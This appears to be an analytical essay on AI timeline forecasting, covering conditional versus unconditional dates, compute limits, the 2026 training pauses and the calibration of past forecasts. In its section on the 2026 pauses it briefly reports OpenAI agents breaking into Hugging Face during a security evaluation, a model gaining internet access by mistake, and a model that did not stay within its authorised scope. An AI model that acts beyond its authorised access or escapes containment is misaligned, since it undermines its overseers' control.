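Each stage has its own delays. A company has to turn a model into a reliable product, and its customers have to change how they work and sometimes wait for new laws. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. It also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. In surveys, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot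 for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

Both examples are about adoption, as is much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for slow change. In September 2025 they wrote that they expected slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall but because impacts will be slow". They also accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. A forecaster could therefore agree with them about the economy and still expect an Automated Coder in 2028. They even consider technical progress easier to predict than its social effects. In their judgement, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was eerily accurate on the technology and wrong about its social effects.

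*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it does not weaken the argument about adoption. Electricity also spread slowly, but that does not imply that the first generators arrived late.

A smaller part of their case concerns capability, because some abilities may require experience that a laboratory can't provide. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a summary of a debate between the two, the most convincing evidence to change Narayanan's mind would be an AI that learned, mostly in a lab, a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. If he is right, milestones that cover all human work will take longer than trends on self-contained tasks imply, because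 AI systems can't get the experience until people let them do the work. Milestones limited to coding would be affected less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to building AI that improves itself without human help. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against that claim, although people at Anthropic still direct the work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make it more likely to be wrong.

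Kapoor and Narayanan reject determinism, but they do not expect governments to hold capability back. In May 2026, they argued that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think that rival states can match the leading systems within months. They think people have many opportunities to influence how they use AI but far fewer to keep a capability from spreading. The essay therefore gives forecasters little reason to put much weight on a slow capability path on the basis of regulation alone.

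### Beliefs about history, and forecasts that fulfil themselves

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied prominent arguments over whether AI will transform society and concluded that the two sides disagree more about the history of technology than about AI systems themselves. "Transformationalists" expect AI to match or surpass people and change society profoundly, though some think this is certain and others only likely. "Skeptics" include those who expect slower growth and those who think long-range predictions about technology have little value.

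Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether new ideas will overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear. Growth accelerates if the answer to the third question is yes and stagnates if it is no.

The evidence doesn't settle the last question. Economists have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that bottlenecks are having the stronger effect, but companies have so far often compensated by hiring more researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about whether progress is exponential or in the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when the curve will flatten. Enthusiasm and doubt have both led to bad extrapolations. The historian Henry Adams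 expected the rate of progress to become practically infinite by 2025, and Modis expected internet use to level off at 72%, but the American figure is now about 92%.

This research shows what kinds of belief appear in the arguments, but it can't measure how much of the disagreement those beliefs cause. It also applies better to distant dates than to near ones. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts nearly agreed on the earliest plausible dates but differed by decades on the latest, which fits the idea that forecasters rely on shared data for the near future and on broader beliefs for the rest.

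Beliefs may also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states which consider AGI inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This is close to MacKenzie's explanation of missile accuracy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a similar finding by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read government AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They called the result a lock-in, because governments that have invested want a return and politicians who have made promises have to keep them.

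Garibay-Petersen and colleagues examined 31 texts about AI, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and likewise treat predictions as attempts to bring about the future they describe. But neither study of texts shows that a prediction caused anyone to spend more. A forecast can fulfil itself only if investors believe it, spend more because of it, and get faster progress in return. Larger training budgets have clearly produced better models. The effect of forecasts on budgets is harder to isolate, because Anthropic's rapid revenue growth would have attracted investors anyway.

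If the effect is real, it can be large enough to matter. A milestone ten doublings away arrives in 60 months if the doubling time is six months. If a widely believed forecast brings in enough money to shorten the doubling time to five months, the milestone arrives 10 months earlier.

A frightening forecast may instead lead people to slow down, as when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after safety incidents. Belief in a forecast also doesn't guarantee that it will come true. Nuclear power had official forecasts, public money and committed companies, but still reached only about a tenth of the projected capacity.

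Feedback of this kind makes a steady trend weaker evidence of future progress than it looks. While investors are confident, each good result attracts funding for the next, and the trend continues. A serious disappointment could reduce spending, which would slow progress and give investors further reason to leave.

### From case histories to probabilities

These accounts give forecasters reasons to consider other paths but rarely include probabilities for them. Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome and state that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They also decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, partly because they think human choices could lead to radically different futures. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't give forecasters a probability for the slower path.

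The cases are also a selected group. Researchers chose the bicycle, the keyboard and the guided missile because people had argued about them or because the outcome looked strange. A technology that improved quickly with little dispute gives a sociologist less to explain. Three or four famous histories can show that institutions sometimes change a date by five years or more, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would have to draw technologies at random from a list made before the outcomes were known, then compare the results with forecasts from the time.

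Social choices can also make a technology arrive sooner. The chip industry beat its own roadmap by two years, and the French government built reactors much faster than the market would have. Critics who cite institutions as a reason for longer AI timelines usually mention regulation and public resistance, but a national programme to build AGI, or a race between two governments, would equally be a social choice.

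Ignoring institutions can make a forecast overconfident, biased or both, depending on the direction of their influence. Suppose a forecaster follows one path with a mean date of 2031 and a standard deviation of two years. The forecaster then gives that path a probability of 60% and adds a faster path with a mean of 2028 and a slower one with a mean of 2034, each with a probability of 20% and the same standard deviation. The variance rises from 4 to 4 + 0.4 × 3² = 7.6, so the standard deviation grows to about 2.8 years, while the mean stays at 2031. Without evidence that institutions are more likely to slow AI than to speed it up, their influence is a reason to widen the forecast's range in both directions without moving its centre.

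## What forecasts hold fixed: money, chips, policy and company decisions

If forecasters accept that companies and governments can change a milestone's date, they can estimate how likely such changes are and include them in the uncertainty band, which gives an unconditional forecast. Or they can forecast only what happens if a stated condition holds, such as steady funding or no political interference.

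In August, Lifland and colleagues chose to forecast progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, which they considered more informative than also trying to guess the chances of various slowdowns. This is a sensible division of labour, since people who study AI research may know little about Congress. But anyone planning for a particular year still has to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

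Let F(t) be the conditional chance that the milestone arrives by date t. Suppose that, with probability q, a halt of length L begins before the milestone. If nothing improves during the halt and progress then resumes at its old speed, the milestone arrives L later. The unconditional chance is:

P(T ≤ t) = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × F(t − L)

Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder is out of date, but it can serve as an example. It gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and 50% by November 2027. Suppose that forecast assumes no halt, and that there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) of a halt that delays arrival by two years. With the halt, the Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027 only if it would otherwise have arrived by November 2025. That date had already passed without one, so the overall chance of arrival by November 2027 is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

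Shorter halts matter less:

| Invented case | Chance of arrival by November 2027 |
|---|---|
| No halt | 50% |
| 30% chance of a six-week halt | 48% |
| Certain six-week halt | 44% |
| 30% chance of a ten-month halt | 38% |
| 30% chance of a two-year halt | 35% |

The six-week figures assume that probability builds up evenly between the published percentiles. On the same assumption, the possible two-year halt delays the 10th percentile by only a month, to February 2027, but the median by 13 months, to December 2028. The chance of arrival by April 2030 falls from 90% to about 80%. Anyone who reads the conditional forecast as unconditional therefore gets a date that is too early and a range that is too narrow.

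Acceleration works the same way, except that the milestone arrives sooner. Suppose the same percentiles described a world where current trends continue, and there was a 20% chance of a national programme bringing the milestone six months closer. The chance of arrival by November 2027 would rise to about 52%. With a 30% chance of the two-year halt as well, it would be about 37%. Read literally, the AI Futures Project's condition leaves no room for acceleration, because nobody can go faster than is feasible, so removing the condition can only make the forecast later.

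The formula also treats a halt as equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, which is doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved too, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would be most likely to stop work when a milestone was close. In the two-year example, the chance that the Automated Coder arrives by November 2027 would fall to 20% if every halt happened in a future where it would otherwise have arrived by then, but would stay at 50% if every halt happened in a slower future.

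### How the condition disappears

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that articles in the Guardian and the Independent contained substantial errors about its forecasts. The Independent had quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" and mentioned that he was very uncertain. The journalists could hardly have reported the condition on the forecast too, because the forecasters did not state it clearly until August.

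Forecasts are hard to compare when their conditions are left out. Metaculus questions usually resolve according to what actually happens, so forecasters there should allow for pauses. Their median may be a year later than Kokotajlo's even if they agree with him completely about the technology. In the example above, a possible two-year halt produced a gap of that size.

Even a clearly stated condition can be hard to apply. Two days after the August forecasts came out, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, so development was no longer going as fast as technically feasible. The November forecast assumed only that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, Amodei described a six-week delay at Anthropic as "substantial". A condition that specified a length, such as "no halt of more than three months at the leading company", would settle the matter.

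### The inputs that have to keep growing

Trend forecasts also depend on conditions that forecasters didn't choose. METR's chart shows only models' time horizons and release dates, but the companies behind the models were using more computing power every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Three more years of such growth would multiply it by 64 to 125.

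Better chips provide part of this increase, and higher spending has to provide the rest. If computing power per dollar improved by 40% a year (an illustrative figure), 4.5-fold annual growth would require spending to rise 3.2-fold a year. After three years, a company would be spending 33 times as much.

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to support that. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rate rose because Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total. Growth this fast can't last long, since three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512.

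Investors can make up a shortfall as long as they remain confident. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest public offering on record. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day but had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had already raised its money, but a company going public after such a fall would raise less.

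Power and chip supply physically limit the size of training runs. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Electricity was one of the tightest constraints, since a single site drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support at most about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Chip supply, which depended on factories for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would allow around 9 × 10²⁹.

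If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they will be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's between late 2028 and late 2029. If the Epoch estimate is about right, computing power can keep growing at this rate through most of this decade but will then run into limits on power and chips. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends much less on those limits than a forecast for 2035.

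METR's November report on Anthropic supports the near-term part of this. METR saw no sign of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### What slower compute growth would do to the dates

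Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what happens to METR's trend if computing power grows more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, A measures how efficiently algorithms use it, and E is the computing power used for research experiments. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency needs more experiments than the last, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. If training and experiments each use a constant share of total computing power, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of that total.

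Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projection, in which growth in computing power stays at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for the 80% time horizon is seven years.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and growth in computing power halves after two years. A milestone five doublings away arrives in month 20, before the slowdown. A milestone ten doublings away still needs four doublings at month 24, and each now takes eight months, so it arrives in month 56 instead of month 40. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth toward a given milestone happens after the slowdown.

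To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and allowing for this increased the delay to a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

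The main equations leave out research labour, human or artificial. They therefore rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without extra computing power. Adding human researchers makes little difference. With them included, halving the growth of computing power cuts the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do research could make a bigger difference. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. In the main model, progress can't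 double in speed unless computing power also grows twice as fast. METR's statement covered only training compute, so faster growth in experimental compute might explain some of the gap. But if AI labour explains most of it, slower growth in computing power would cause shorter delays than Whitfill and colleagues estimate, though it would still cause some because AI systems need chips to do research.

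Their dates are also outdated. They used a doubling time of seven months, but the more recent figure of 3.6 months puts a one-month time horizon in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown could still delay milestones that arrive after 2028.

### The pauses of 2026

Deliberate slowdowns were largely hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work:

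| Company and month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

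OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August, according to its statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, which companies use after the initial training, or pretraining. In its account of how it secured its research systems, OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it later wrote that the August pause had not halted all research.

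The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no clear effect from the summer pauses. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 14 or 15. But at 15 points a year, a complete two-week halt would lower the score by only 0.6 points. A single model's score has differed by 0.4 points between editions of Epoch's tables, so such a small effect would be hard to see. OpenAI also released Astra on 3 September, before its second pause. The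 index staying near its trend is therefore weak evidence that pauses have little effect.

The trend has been changing, which makes small delays even harder to see. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

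METR's figures for Anthropic are more informative because they include models that finished training as late as September or October, after the company had paused its riskier training environments. Even so, progress over the year was 1.9 times the earlier rate. At that speed, Anthropic would have to stop completely for about 25 weeks a year to return to the earlier rate, and a six-week halt would still leave it at nearly 1.7 times that rate.

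### Longer pauses and the politics of pacing

OpenAI's August and September pauses added up to 25 days, about 7% of a year. Some people in the industry want a much longer slowdown. In July, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In September, Amodei argued that another year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety work. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported calls for restraint.

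They disagree on how to slow down, and others oppose slowing down at all. President Donald Trump is the loudest opponent, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Smaller AI companies fear that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. Other critics warn that Chinese companies would overtake American ones.

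This opposition makes an American law requiring a long halt unlikely in the near future. Further voluntary pauses are still possible, and a more serious incident could change the government's position. None of the published timelines gives a tested estimate of the chance of a long halt, so 30% is only an example. Forecasters could publish the unconditional date for several values of q instead of choosing one.

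### When only one company stops

The formula for a halt assumes that everyone stops, but the Automated Coder arrives as soon as any leading company builds it. Let T_A be the date on which the leader would get there, T_B the date on which its closest rival would, and d the delay at the leader. The milestone arrives at:

T = min(T_A + d, T_B)

If the leader would have reached the milestone in June 2028 and the rival in August, a six-week delay at the leader postpones the milestone by six weeks, but a two-year delay postpones it by only two months, because the rival reaches it first.

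Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the American companies and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, WPXI reports. If so, a pause by one American company could delay the milestone by a few months at most. A pause by all of them could delay it by up to about a year, or longer if Chinese developers also stopped. These limits assume that a pause would not change how fast rivals progress. It would slow rivals that depend on copying the leader, but rivals could also speed up by hiring the leader's engineers or winning over its customers.

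The August pause shows that one company can slow down without the whole industry slowing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. The two-year halt in the earlier example would therefore require either an agreement among nearly all the leading developers or a shortage that affected them all.

### Delayed releases and delayed capability

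A company can also postpone a release without slowing its research. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. The model already existed, so the decision kept it from customers without limiting what OpenAI could build.

The public soon had a replacement. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. The leading model in late September had scored 58, but the two scores are comparable only if the scale did not change in between.

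Public releases can therefore make progress look faster or slower than it is. Counting only the models available at the time, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up about 1.7-fold. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9-fold, because it included newer, unreleased models, as thezvi explains.

The wording of the milestone determines which delays matter. The definition of an Automated Coder does not require a public release, so a company could reach that milestone privately, and shelving a release would not change the date. But if a forecast question requires a publicly available model, the same decision could delay the milestone by months.

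On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new frontier models and separately postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Only the postponement directly delays capability, and only partly, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

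Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses each newly trained model for research on future ones. If a company produced a new model every 60 days and all its research depended on the latest one, the wait would stretch each cycle to 74 days, making progress about 19% slower. The real effect should be much smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Release delays can still slow capability indirectly, since a company that postpones a product gives up revenue that would have paid for computing power. Investors do not seem to have minded so far. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delays.

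## Have forecasters been overconfident?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of the Automated Coder or AGI, because neither has arrived. But forecasters have made many shorter-range predictions, such as how well AI systems would do on a particular benchmark by the end of 2025. Some of those outcomes are now known, so we can check whether forecasters gave intervals that were too narrow and whether they expected progress too soon or too late.

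### How to measure overconfidence

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. Coverage is unreliable when there are few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals on ten unrelated questions, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer outcomes will fall inside them. With 100 unrelated questions, 60 or fewer outcomes would almost never fall inside the intervals.

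Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster can reach exactly 80% by giving absurdly wide intervals on eight questions and absurdly narrow ones on two. Scoring rules avoid this problem by grading the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of that probability:

S = ln(p)

The score is zero for complete certainty in the right answer and becomes more negative as p falls. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.61. Saying 90% gives −0.76, and saying 50% gives −0.69.

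The logarithmic score also shows when a narrow forecast is worth the risk. Suppose a narrow forecast gives the true range of dates a 60% chance when it is right and 2% when it is wrong, while a broad forecast gives it 25% and 10% in those same cases.

| Case | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast | Advantage of narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast is right | ln(0.60) = −0.51 | ln(0.25) = −1.39 | +0.88 |
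| Narrow forecast is wrong | ln(0.02) = −3.91 | ln(0.10) = −2.30 | −1.61 |

If the narrow forecast is right with probability q, it scores better on average than the broad one when 0.88 × q is greater than 1.61 × (1 − q). This requires q to be above about 65%, because one miss lowers the score by almost as much as two hits raise it. A narrow forecast stated with 60% confidence and right 60% of the time still scores worse on average than the broad one, because it puts too little probability on the dates where the other outcomes fall.

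### Intervals that cannot all be right

*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) found overconfidence before any of its forecasting questions had an answer. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, requesting a 90% interval for most quantities. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right, but most gave narrow ranges. These ranges were so spread out that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers will be wrong.

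If the participants were well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would contain the right answer on average. A failure on one question could be bad luck, but Carlini saw the same pattern throughout the survey, among people who expected AGI soon and people who thought language models would never be useful. This is evidence of overconfidence but not of bias, since the ranges are clearly too narrow even if the answers are unknown. The participants were volunteers, though, and many may have had little practice at giving intervals.

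Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence of overconfidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. If the experts differ because each knows something useful that the others don't, all of them could be well calibrated. But if their differences have nothing to do with the truth, the combined forecast is correct, and every distribution is a bell curve, then the average expert's 80% interval would contain the outcome only about 54% of the time.

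### Benchmark forecasts were often too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that panel, held an earlier tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later happened:

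| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average logarithmic score was −2.60 for the superforecasters and −1.55 for the experts, which means the experts typically gave the true result almost three times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

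Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of replacing a trend line with unaided judgement.

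The institute's newer panel has also underestimated progress on some benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader commented on the post that the set contained only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five correct solutions and 14% is about two, so solving about three more problems than forecast for 2026 made the 2030 forecast appear five years too late.

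The panel's forecasts of the time horizon are easier to interpret. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original long-run figure. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all of the growth that experts had expected by December had already happened.

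Benjamin Todd, who also joined the panel, did better on this question, with a forecast of 6 hours and a range of roughly 5 to 9. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, he predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the five formal forecasts he could score, three results fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about 26% of the time, or 8% of the time if they were 90% intervals. His record is therefore stronger evidence that he tended to underestimate progress than that his intervals were too narrow.

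Todd identifies two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one. He also treated a two-point gain on a benchmark as the same step at any score. At low scores, AI tends to improve by a constant ratio, so going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

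Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027. These prizes are for some of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers to a similar question from a panel of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. An early solution is consistent with that forecast, and judging whether the experts expected progress to be too slow would require the probability they gave to a solution in the first year or two.

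People who already expected fast progress came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Level around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
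| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and three were too low, with the biggest error on revenue. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave participants a revenue figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue had reached $6.4 billion by the end of the year, so even a forecast of threefold growth from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

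The respondents with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the others. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter for AGI.

Forecasters have long erred in both directions on other measures. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. A review of forecasts for 2022 and 2023, co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper, concluded that progress in language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most others. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had published full probability distributions for two benchmarks, was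 less surprised. The results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

An outcome can surprise a forecaster and still fall within the forecaster's interval. Cotra judged her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon much too conservative, but she had given a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By September the leading model's time horizon was roughly 40 hours. An 80% interval running up to her 90th percentile may still contain the year-end result, unless that result is far above 40 hours.

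### General milestones often came later than predicted

Predictions of human-level AI have a much longer record, and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects examples. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that he was confident of humanlike computers by around 2010, because of exponential growth in computing.

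The archive lists predictions that failed or are still open but none that came true, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. Some of its examples also don't prove overconfidence. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, he also gave a 45% chance to what happened, and his logarithmic score is only −0.80. Moravec's failed prediction is more serious because he gave a date and said he was confident of it.

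Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows that AI can progress quickly on a task while a broader milestone remains distant. In 2016 he said that within five years computers would read scans better than people and radiologists would no longer be needed. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton now calls this "way early". He says that cheaper readings led hospitals to perform more scans, and that radiologists do much more than interpret images. He had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans. Hinton estimates that US authorities have now approved about 100 AI systems for interpreting medical images.

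Company leaders have also named dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success and four failures among the prominent predictions it had settled by September. The failures were Hinton's prediction, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

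Todd is more generous to company leaders. He finds that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a prediction as failed whether the event happens a month late or never. The ledger also focuses on the most prominent claims, while Todd looks at only 18 months of progress.

A few of these claims are only now reaching their deadlines. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do from start to finish, a period that ends in January 2027. Because he said "might", no outcome could clearly prove him wrong, which is a reason to ask for a probability.

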